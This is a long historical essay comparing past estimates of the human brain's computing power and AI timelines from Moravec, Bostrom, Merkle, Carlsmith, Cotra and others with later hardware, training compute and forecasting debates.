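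The moderator thought the claim could be tested, because Penrose would be wrong if people built intelligent computers. Lovejoy replied that consciousness, unlike behaviour, perhaps cannot be tested, and that a machine might behave exactly like a person without being conscious. The moderator answered that Penrose had also denied computers "genuine understanding, insight, or intelligence", which observers could judge without deciding whether the machine was conscious.

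## The forecasts compared with what happened

The writers of the 1980s and 1990s forecast both hardware with the computing power of a human brain and machines that think as well as a person, usually giving a later date for the second. Later readers have sometimes confused the two forecasts. *Mind Children* contains both, which has led to a dispute about what Moravec predicted.

### Did Moravec predict human-level AI for 2010?

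In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) invented conversations with several past forecasters. His imaginary Moravec predicts "strong AI" (human-level machine intelligence) in about 2010. Scene Wiki's *Hans Moravec* page summarizes the essay but leaves out the word "imaginary" and states as fact that Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010.

In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called this a misreading and quoted the sentence he took to be its source. The sentence is about hardware. If computers kept improving at the same rate, Moravec wrote, a supercomputer costing $10 million would reach the 10^13 operations per second of a humanlike computer before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 would do so by 2030. (In 2004 he remembered the price of the second machine as $10,000.)

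Moravec's *Mind Children* gives later dates for intelligence. Kirkus Reviews (1988) quoted its opening line, in which Moravec says that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years, or by 2038. The publisher's description gives forty years for human equivalence, in perceiving and acting as well as reasoning. A section heading on page 68 also gives forty years, and Moravec's defenders cite it as a forecast for 2028. But Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, skimmed the book and took the forty years to refer to computing power on a personal computer. The only forecast he found for machines that surpass people in every important way was the fifty-year one.

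The 2010 reading is therefore wrong, and 2028 is a little too definite. Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec may have postponed his predicted dates between 1988 and 1998, as his earlier prediction came to look less likely. However, only three years after the book, Moravec (1991) predicted in *The Universal Robot* that robots would have the brainpower of a reptile and "the personality of a washing machine" in 2000 to 2010, and most human abilities in 2030 to 2040. It is hard to believe that in 1988 he had expected human-level minds by 2010.

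Moravec thought, as he later told Hanson, that progress in AI depended on the machines most researchers could afford, and few could afford one for $10 million. This weakens the argument for 2010, which is that if slow computers are what holds AI back, the first computer as fast as a brain should be nearly enough. By 1999 he expected human-level machines to arrive at least ten years after the hardware. He expected home computers to reach 10^14 instructions per second before 2030, while the publisher's description of Moravec (1999), *Robot*, gives 2040 for human-level machines. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with that much computing power to start rivaling people by 2050.

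### When supercomputers passed the brain estimates

The TOP500 project has ranked the world's fastest computers twice a year since 1993, by their measured speed at solving a large system of linear equations. The last column of the table gives the year a listed computer first passed each speed.

| Speed (ops) | Whose estimate for the brain | Forecast for a supercomputer | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
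| 10^12 | Moravec, 1974 | About 1986, later about 2000 | 1997 |
| 10^13 | Moravec, 1988 | Before 2010, for $10 million | 2002 |
| 10^14 | Moravec, 1997 | 2004 to 2008 (Bostrom) | 2005 |
| 10^16 | Merkle, 1989 | None | 2011 |
| 10^17 | Bostrom, 1997 | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |

Moravec's earliest forecast was the least accurate. In 1976 he expected a million dollars to buy the power of a million PDP-10s within about ten years. In the mid-1980s a Cray 2, which cost far more, had about a thousandth of that power. Moravec recalls that by the end of the 1970s he had lengthened his forecast to about twenty years for a supercomputer, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. That date was about right. The first computer on the lists above 10^12 belonged to Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, which had not bought it for AI.

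The forecast in *Mind Children* also came true earlier than predicted. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10^13 operations per second in 2002, but it cost hundreds of millions of dollars. By 2004 Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers into a system that cost about $6 million, and had measured its speed at more than 10^13 operations per second.

Bostrom forecast well at both ends of his range. The figure of 2.5 × 10^17 that he seems to have used before rounding also fits his forecast, since Japan's Fugaku passed it in 2020. He had expected silicon technology to reach its physical limits in about 2007 and listed several ways around them. Manufacturers kept shrinking silicon circuits after that, and much of the extra speed came from running more processors in parallel, which was on his list. He had also allowed AI researchers up to ten more years to get comparable machines. They hardly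 had to wait. In May 2018 Google announced a system for its own AI work that could do more than 10^17 operations per second, a month before a computer on the TOP500 lists passed that speed, although Google was counting less precise arithmetic.

### The $1,000 computer

Cheap computers reached the brain estimates with graphics cards made for video games. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, which went on sale in 2017 for $699, has a peak speed of 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Installed in a modest computer, it meets the 1988 forecast for personal computers about thirteen years early. The date for the later figure, 10^14, depends on what kind of arithmetic counts. Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti passed it in 2018 at $1,199, but only in special circuits that multiply low-precision numbers for neural networks. The RTX 5090 passed it in ordinary single-precision arithmetic in January 2025, at a list price of $1,999, or roughly $1,000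 in 1998 dollars. Moravec had forecast that cheap machines would have the required hardware in the 2020s.

Moravec had not expected the cheap computing power he forecast to come from a special-purpose chip. In the 1998 commentary to which Hanson contributed, a systems architect named Dan Clemmensen asked why the cheap machine had to be a general-purpose computer. He guessed that $6,000 worth of reprogrammable chips would give a good desktop computer the power of Deep Blue, and concluded that hardware for human-level AI already existed. By Moravec's figures, matching the brain would have taken about thirty of these machines. Moravec agreed that specialized hardware sometimes helps, and gave "the graphics hardware now augmenting processors" as an example, but thought the advantage might not last. Clemmensen answered, correctly at least for graphics hardware, that whenever the main processor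 catches up with one task, hardware designers find a harder one.

### Why peak speed flatters the computer

The speeds given for graphics cards are peak speeds. Manufacturers calculate them by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the operations each can finish per second, assuming that no unit ever has to wait. Moravec took his MIPS figures for 1990s computers from benchmark programs that also test memory and other parts of the machine, so a peak speed makes a computer look faster than his measure would.

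Even supercomputers fall short of their peak speeds. In 1998, Bostrom reported that a 10^13 ops American computer was coming. It arrived in 2000 with a peak of 1.2 × 10^13, but its best result on the TOP500 test was about 7 × 10^12. High speeds are easier to reach on that test because a program solving linear equations can use each number many times after fetching it from memory. Summit, the computer that passed 10^17 in 2018, reached only about 3 × 10^15 on another standard benchmark, which does much less arithmetic for each number it fetches.

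A simulated brain could have the same trouble. Suppose each synapse takes up one byte, as Moravec assumed, and the program reads that byte whenever a signal arrives. The RTX 5090 can read about 1.8 × 10^12 bytes per second from its memory, so it could handle at most 1.8 × 10^12 signals per second, less than 2% of its peak speed. The card also has only 32 gigabytes of memory, so Moravec's 10^14 bytes for the brain would fill about 3,000 cards. They would cost $6 million at list price, about what Virginia Tech paid for its supercomputer.

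In *Mind Children*, Moravec had given a lower memory requirement of 10^14 bits, or 12.5 terabytes. The blog post *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* (2025) calls his hardware forecast "shockingly good" but notes that its success on memory depends on whether he meant disk space, which is already cheap enough, or working memory, which might not be cheap enough until 2030.

### Robots and neural networks

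The intelligence forecasts have been less accurate so far. According to a reader's review of Moravec's *Mind Children*, the book predicts a general-purpose home robot within ten years, or by 1998. In 1991 Moravec moved the date to between 2000 and 2010. He expected these robots to climb stairs, clean bathrooms, cook gourmet meals and tune up cars, and to need about 10^9 operations per second.

Moravec's robot forecast can be tested more clearly than any of the forecasts about human intelligence, because he named the task, the computing power and the decade. Personal computers reached 10^9 instructions per second soon after 2000, on schedule, but the robot he predicted was not on sale in 2010. In 2004 Moravec described a company, Seegrid, that was building self-navigating vehicles with computers of about that speed. By then he equated 10^9 operations per second with the brainpower of a guppy,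 whereas in 1991 he had equated it with that of a reptile.

His timetable continued with robots that learn from reward and punishment in the 2010s, and robots that rehearse their actions in a simulated world in the 2020s. Researchers have built systems that do both, but by those dates they had not built the ordinary household robot that was supposed to come first and fund the later ones.

Moravec also misjudged the methods. In 1991 he listed neural nets and massive parallelism among the fads of the 1980s, which he said always produced simple demonstrations and then bogged down on real problems. He expected the first universal robots to use perhaps ten conventional processors. The AI that has since made the most progress consists of neural networks running on chips with thousands of small arithmetic units. He was right about the demonstrations of the time, but they ran on computers much slower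 than today's. By his own argument about computing power, that slowness should have made him more hopeful about the methods.

Bostrom expected neural networks to succeed with help from neuroscience. The fifteen years he allowed for learning the brain's basic principles ended in 2012. By then, neuroscientists had not given engineers a learning rule from the cortex that would produce a thinking machine, and they still disagree about which rules the cortex uses. That same year, three researchers at the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest with a neural network they had trained on two consumer graphics cards using backpropagation, the method Bostrom had thought would scale badly. Engineers did borrow the idea of artificial neurons from the brain, which could count in his favour, but they did so decades before he wrote.

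Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023, though he had said he would be surprised only if it came after 2030. Moravec's dates of 2028 to 2040 are still ahead. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, the essayist Gwern (2026) calls the hardware forecast "remarkably accurate" and writes of Moravec's vindication. He says language models now write, code and reason well but remain physically incompetent, and robots are still confined to factories. He also asks whether AI is ahead of or behind Moravec's schedule.

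People in 2026 disagree about whether the best AI systems are human-level, partly because they disagree about what to test. The standard in *Mind Children* was a machine that matches people at perceiving and acting as well as reasoning. As Gwern describes it, AI does not yet meet that standard, however well it does on written problems. Moravec had long held that reasoning is the easier part for a computer, so the gap would not have surprised him. But he expected robots to learn to see and move first, and reasoning programs to be combined with them in the 2030s.

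### Thirty years of thought and one training run

The hardware forecasts left out the computing needed to train a mind, which in current AI is very large. A person who has been thinking for thirty years has, by Moravec's estimate of the brain, used

30 years × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds per year × 10^14 operations per second ≈ 10^23 operations.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing used in AI, has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, a language model released in 2025. If one floating-point operation counts as one of Moravec's instructions, that is 5,000 times as much computing as the person used. Blue Gene/L, the computer that passed his estimate in 2005, would have needed about 60,000 years to train Grok 4. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots on a much faster factory computer, but even at the 10^17 operations per second his plan implied,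 training Grok 4 would take 160 years.

To finish Grok 4's training in 100 days, a computer would have to sustain about 6 × 10^19 operations per second, nearly 600,000 times Moravec's figure. Reaching that speed would take 19 more doublings, or 19 to 29 years at the doubling times Bostrom used, which moves the date from 2005 to between 2024 and 2034. The result depends on the choice of 100 days, and nobody knows whether human-level AI needs more or less training than Grok 4. Still, the calculation suggests how a forecaster could predict hardware speeds correctly and expect human-level AI decades too early.

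The blogger who reviewed *Mind Children* thought it plausible that a supercomputer of the 2010s could have run a human-level AI, though not necessarily trained one. If so, the old estimates could still hold for running a mind. How inefficient training looks depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power is used. At Bostrom's upper figure of 10^17 operations per second, a brain performs about 10^26 operations in thirty years, and Grok 4's training used only five times as many.

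## How the figures entered later estimates, 2000 to 2026

In a 1998 comment on Moravec's paper, Sandberg put the brain at 10^16 instructions per second. The next year, *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg 1999) worked out how large, dense and fast a computer could become within the laws of physics. One of its examples is a diamond sphere 9,000 kilometres in radius that might perform 10^49 operations per second. Merkle had divided the speed of his desktop machine by a brain estimate to express it as a number of people. Sandberg could easily have done the same for his machines with his 1998 figure, but he left it out of the paper.

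He took two other things from Moravec's books. One was the idea that a mind could exist as software. The other was a ceiling of about 10^15 switches per second for molecular machinery, which would break its own chemical bonds at higher speeds. He described the brain itself by a ratio, which compares the time a signal needs to cross a system with the time one of its parts needs to change state:

S = length / (signal speed × switching time).

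For the brain, he used a size of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a neuron response time of a thousandth of a second, which makes S about 1. This means a signal can cross the brain in roughly the time a neuron takes to respond. For a microprocessor of 1999, S was a hundredth or less, and for the internet it was about 3.

The ratio is a check on Drexler's million-fold speed-up. A copy of the brain at its natural size, with signals near the speed of light and parts that switch in a billionth of a second, would have an S of about a third, so distance would not slow it down. If the parts switched a thousand times faster, S would rise above 300, and each part would spend most of its time waiting for signals from the others.

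### Hall's ratings of 16 and 13.5

J. Storrs Hall, unlike Sandberg, used the old totals. In a 2009 Foresight Institute essay, he reprinted a passage from his book *Beyond AI* (2007) in which he rated brains and computers by the exponent of 10 in their operations per second. He gave a retina 9, a top-end personal computer of 2007 11, and a person doing sums with pencil and paper about −2.

For the brain, Hall added exponents of 11 for the number of neurons, 4 for the connections per neuron and 2 for the firing rate to get 17, the same as Bostrom's upper figure. He then cut it to 16, because all three inputs were maximums and a brain doesn't always run at full capacity. He called this rating a "Kurzweil HEPP", for human-equivalent processing power. Kurzweil's own 1999 figure was close, at 2 × 10^16, but he had assumed a tenth as many connections and twice the firing rate, and had applied no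 discount.

Hall also averaged the 13 from *Mind Children* and the 14 from Moravec's later book to get a "Moravec HEPP" of 13.5, and gave the same reason, that the brain is not always working at full capacity. That reason suits a product of three maxima but not Moravec's figures, since neither was a maximum, and the later one replaced the earlier because Moravec had changed his mind about how to scale up a retina. Hall added a third rating, 11, in honour of Minsky, who kept insisting that existing computers were fast enough. Hall based it on what a good computer could do in 2007, so it contains no information about brains.

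Hall thought Moravec's estimate was the best guess of the three. By 2009 a graphics card that cost about $500 could perform a couple of trillion operations per second, which Hall had not expected. Sixteen of these cards, costing $8,000 in total, would have reached a rating of 13.5 at peak speed.

### The 2008 roadmap and its levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom collected eighteen estimates of the brain's speed or memory in an appendix to their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. They included Merkle's energy limit and his retina range, Bostrom's 10^17, Thomas Landauer's billion bits and von Neumann's 10^20 bits. Merkle's synapse count of 10^16 appears only as the top of his final range, and Sandberg's own 10^16 is missing.

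Sandberg and Bostrom made two errors in reporting Moravec's estimates. They cite *Mind Children* alongside his later work for a total of 10^14, but the figure in the book is 10^13. They also write that his method gives 1,000 MIPS per neuron, which was his figure for a whole retina. His figure for a neuron was a thousand instructions per second, a millionth as much.

Uploading a particular brain requires knowing how much detail the copy must contain. Nobody knew, so they made a separate estimate for each level of detail instead of choosing one figure from this list. Some of those estimates follow.

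| What the program tracks | Parts | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections between 10^8 groups | 100 | 10^15 |
| Single neurons that fire | 10^15 connections between 10^11 neurons | 1,000 | 10^18 |
| Voltages and ion channels within neurons | 10^15 compartments | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| Proteins and other chemicals | 10^19 quantities | 10,000 | 10^26 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 |

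The top row looks like a revision of Sandberg's 1998 calculation. It has the same 10^8 groups and 100 steps per second but a tenth as many connections, so the estimate falls from 10^16 to 10^15.

The second row starts from the same 10^15 synapses that Merkle used. Merkle counted only the signals that arrive, ten per second at each synapse, whereas here the program updates every synapse a thousand times per second whether or not anything has arrived. Bostrom had reached the same 10^18 in his 1997 note on timing. (Sandberg and Bostrom list ten operations for each update, which would make 10^19, so they seem to have lost a factor of ten somewhere.)

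The range of estimates had widened from five powers of ten to twenty-eight, and nearly all of the added range lay above the old estimates. The lower rows of the table include what the earlier writers had chosen to leave out, mainly the cell's internal workings and chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom repeated Bostrom's reassurance that precision hardly matters, because needing ten times as much computation adds only about five years to the wait. That holds within one level of detail, but going from simulating neurons' firing to simulating their voltages and ion channels multiplies the computation by 10,000. By their own projections, this postponed a million-dollar emulation from 2019 to 2033, or from 2042 to 2068 if supercomputers improved no faster than ordinary machines.

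They also reported simulations that people had actually run, a kind of evidence that Merkle and Moravec never had for a whole brain. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10^11 simple neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors running at 3 gigahertz. One second of activity took 50 days, or 4.3 million seconds. To keep pace with a real brain he would have needed

27 × 3 × 10^9 × 4.3 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^17 processor cycles per second.

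If one cycle counts as about one operation, this figure falls between Bostrom's upper figure and the roadmap's 10^18. It includes some extra computation, because Izhikevich could not store the strengths of all the synapses and had to regenerate the connections at every step.

A more detailed simulation on an IBM machine in 2006 had 22 million neurons, each with six compartments. It ran at 11.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s and took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second, so running in real time would have required about 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s per neuron, or 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s for a whole brain. The Blue Brain project had allowed nearly the same amount per neuron.

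These runs show how much computing power two programs used. Neither simulated network could see, talk or remember a face, so the programmers could not tell whether they had included too much detail or too little.

### What Carlsmith kept and what he changed

Carlsmith took up the question in 2020 after Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested some arguments about it. He consulted more than 30 experts, including Drexler, Hanson and Sandberg. He calls Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts "classic analyses". He also repeats the old objection that a fast computer still needs software, but adds that both men knew this and argued about it.

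Three of his four methods clearly resemble methods from the 1980s and 1990s. He calls the counting method "mechanistic" because it estimates how much computing it would take to reproduce the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do the brain's tasks. Here is how his inputs compare with earlier ones.

| Estimate | Synapses | Signals or updates per synapse per second | Operations for each | Result per second |
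|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 |
| Bostrom, 1997 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 (bits) | 2.5 × 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Hall, 2007 | 10^15 | 100 | 1 | 10^17, cut to 10^16 |
| Roadmap, firing neurons, 2008 | 10^15 | 1,000 | 1, as the total implies | 10^18 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 10^13 to 10^17 |

Carlsmith assumed a much lower firing rate than the earlier writers and more operations per signal. Most of them had counted each signal as one operation without discussing the choice. He treated the number of operations per signal as unknown and gave it a hundredfold range, which accounts for half the orders of magnitude his final estimate spans.

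Carlsmith's "functional" method adds a second region, the visual cortex, to retina scaling. Engineers can compare the work of the visual cortex with that of image-recognition networks. One such network, ResNet-152, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture, or 10^11 FLOP/s at ten pictures per second. That is the bottom of the range Moravec gave for the whole visual system in 1976. Seeing involves more than naming the object in a photograph, so a complete substitute for the visual cortex would presumably need more computation. Carlsmith takes the visual cortex as weak evidence that the range he got by counting isn't much too low.

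The energy method changed more than the others. Merkle divided the brain's power by the energy of a nerve impulse, while Carlsmith divides it by Rolf Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit. At 20 watts, a brain could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second, over three million times Merkle's limit. This upper limit is much safer because it doesn't depend on axon dimensions, but it rules out very little. Carlsmith thinks there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

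*AI Timelines on the Precipice*, a forum post, lowers this ceiling by converting logic operations into arithmetic. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes 409 simple logic operations by the post's count, so 2 × 10^22 logic operations per second become 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Merkle had skipped this conversion when he compared gates with synapses. The result is probably still too high, because twenty watts could power only a third of the 2 × 10^22 operations per second at body temperature, and floating-point addition takes more logic operations than integer addition, since the computer must first align the exponents.

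Carlsmith's fourth method starts from the rate at which the brain moves information. The closest parallel in the older work is Merkle's suggestion to rate a brain by the total distance its impulses travel. Carlsmith discusses the method briefly and has not vetted others' estimates based on it.

### How much of 10^15 is new evidence

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. This falls between Moravec's 10^14 and Merkle's 10^16, and is close to Merkle's energy limit of 2 × 10^15. It could be read as three decades of work converging on an answer.

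Some of the evidence is new. The lower firing rates are based on research that Merkle and Bostrom did not use, including studies of the brain's energy budget, and they remove most of the excess in the old counts. Carlsmith's interviews are also new evidence of a sort, since many of the experts had no connection with nanotechnology or transhumanism, but he warns that the way he found them probably favoured people sympathetic to lower figures.

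The rest of Carlsmith's calculation follows the older ones but uses wider ranges. The midpoints of his ranges, in powers of ten, are 3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.3 signals per second and 10 operations per signal, which multiply to about 10^15 operations per second. Compared with Merkle's inputs, the first two figures together lower the total about a hundredfold, and the third raises it tenfold. Nobody has measured how many operations a signal is worth. Assuming one operation moves the midpoint to 10^14, which agrees with Moravec, while assuming a hundred moves it to 10^16, which agrees with Merkle.

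A range as wide as 10^13 to 10^17 was almost certain to agree with the earlier work. It runs from Moravec's 1988 figure to Bostrom's 1997 figure and contains eight of the eleven estimates made between 1974 and 1998. Several results near 10^15 are also in different units. Merkle's unit was a nerve impulse travelling a millimetre, the roadmap's was a message between groups of neurons, and Carlsmith's is an arithmetic operation.

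A working simulation of a small nervous system would test the counting method much better than further agreement among estimates could. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and biologists have had a map of them since 1986. Even with Bostrom's generous inputs of 100 signals per second and five bits per signal, simulating the worm would take only 3.5 million operations per second, less than a 1993 personal computer could do. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Researchers lacked measurements of what each cell does with its inputs, not computing power, and they lack the same measurements for the human brain.

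Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s has become a routine input. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog of his former colleague Ajeya Cotra, uses it for the brain of a ten-year-old without further argument. Cotra had drawn on Carlsmith's analysis for her own forecasts, so the post adds no support for the estimate.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2020 Cotra combined brain-based figures with estimates of how much computing it would take to train a machine of that size, then forecast when someone could afford the training. Her median date was in the 2050s. The forecasts of the 1990s had left out training and covered only the cost of running a mind.

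In his 2021 essay featuring an imaginary Moravec, Yudkowsky attacked both kinds of forecast. He argued that machines and brains use resources in different ways, so knowing how much a brain uses is almost no help in predicting when a machine will match the brain's abilities. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody should have expected thinking machines to arrive when engineers learned to supply a computer with that much power. He thought the same reasoning applied to operations per second.

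The example is a little unfair, because a computer fast enough to run a good copy of a brain could in principle do what the brain does, while a supply of electricity alone could not. The brain figure is therefore an upper bound on the computing power needed by someone who already has the program. Yudkowsky objects that nobody can get a date from such a bound, since the builders may find a method that needs less computing power sooner, or may have no method when the hardware arrives. McCarthy had told Moravec much the same in 1976.

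The objection also applies more to some estimates than to others. For his upper figure, Bostrom assumed that a machine would do roughly what the synapses do. Moravec asked from the start how many instructions an engineer's program would need. For the retina, he had therefore already allowed for the difference Yudkowsky had in mind, but he had no such programs for the other 99.999% of the brain.

Language models have since given Yudkowsky's premise some support. *Hurtling through 2026* puts the best of them at perhaps 4 × 10^11 FLOP for each token (a word or piece of a word) they process. At 250 tokens per second, that is 10^14 FLOP/s, Moravec's figure for the brain. But training Grok 4 took 5,000 times as much computing as thirty years of thought at Moravec's rate. If these systems are anything like a substitute for a mind, they need relatively little computing to run and far more to train.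 A forecaster could not have predicted that difference from the brain's speed alone, even knowing it exactly.

Gwern raises the same difficulty in his questions for Moravec. He asks whether Moravec would still scale up from the retina today, or would instead estimate training, data or the efficiency of algorithms. Gwern also had an AI model draft a second list, which includes the question of which part of the forecast was right only by accident.

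### The 1976 essay in 2025

Moravec's oldest argument found new readers while researchers were debating how far more computing would take AI. In *Reflections on 2025*, dated 30 December, Samuel Albanie (2025) presents *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* as an early statement of what he calls the "Compute Theory of Everything". Albanie had spent months at Oxford designing specialised networks for computer vision, and in early 2021 a simpler system trained with far more computing beat them.

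He retells Moravec's calculation for vision with two changes. He gives ten billion operations per second as the speed of the optic nerve, but in the essay that figure is for the visual cortex. He also reports that the PDP-10 fell short by a factor of more than a million, which makes the gap larger because it omits the discount that brought Moravec's own answer for vision down to 100,000.

Albanie is mainly interested in the claim in Moravec's 1998 paper that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. He writes that betting against Moravec "has historically been a great way to miss the big trends in AI", and expects the computers now under construction to produce another large advance. This has some force as a reply to Yudkowsky, because Moravec reasoned from computing power and was right about the direction of the field when most of its leaders disagreed with him.

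It is a defence of the trend, but the trend is no better evidence for the brain figure than it was in 1998. A blogger who reprinted part of the essay in *The compute theory of everything* (2026) accepted that AI needs enough computing, but thought the design of language models was too limited for more computing to solve every problem. So McCarthy's doubt has survived too, now about systems that work far better than any he had seen.

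### Why Cotra's date slipped

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander thought Cotra's median forecast, in the 2050s, was about twenty years too late. He blames her estimate of how quickly researchers would learn to train the same system with less computing, not the brain figure. She had expected gains of about 30% a year, but later data suggested 200%. Together with faster growth in the computing itself, this meant that effective computing power grew 10.7-fold each year instead of 3.6-fold.

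Alexander says the forecast spanned about twelve powers of ten, which would take 22 years at the slower rate of progress and 12 at the faster. A tenfold error in the brain figure would have moved the date by less than two years at either rate, so the rate mattered more than the brain figure, as it did in Bostrom's forecast.

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was partly right. Alexander sees no sign so far of the kind of revolution in method that would have made Cotra's measurements useless. But Yudkowsky had also argued that if the current method needed until the 2050s, people would find a quicker one, so the date was likely to be earlier for one reason or another. That argument looks right to Alexander.

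*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) answers that this gives the method too much credit. Estimating how much computing human-level AI needs is the hard part of such a forecast, and by this account Cotra got it badly wrong. Kokotajlo had praised her model, but he replaced its brain-based figures with his own estimates of how much computing AI would need.

Alexander's own diagnosis supports one point in the reply. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third every year, a brain figure can't set a fixed requirement. After ten years, the same result would take less than a fifty-thousandth of the computing. Cotra's framework can include this as another growth rate, and it worked reasonably well once that rate was corrected. But it would then also have worked with many other starting figures, so its success is little evidence that 10^15 is right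 for the brain.

### A child, a language model and a video game

The brain figure matters less in forecasting than in some other uses, such as comparing how efficiently people and AI models learn. In June 2026 Fable, one of Anthropic's models, finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours of play. *Hurtling through 2026* suggests that a typical ten-year-old would need a similar time, and proposes comparing the two learners' efficiency by how much computation each uses to reach the same result. It uses 10^15 FLOP/s for the child and judges the model significantly more efficient.

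In this comparison, even a tenfold change in the brain estimate can change whether the child or the model is more efficient. A model that uses 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token would have to process 2,500 tokens per second to use as much computing as the child. With Moravec's 1997 estimate, the threshold falls to 250 tokens per second, and with his 1988 estimate, to 25. A model that has to read the screen and write out its plans might well exceed 25, which would make the child more efficient. With Bostrom's 10^17, the model would be more efficient at any speed below 250,000 tokens per second.
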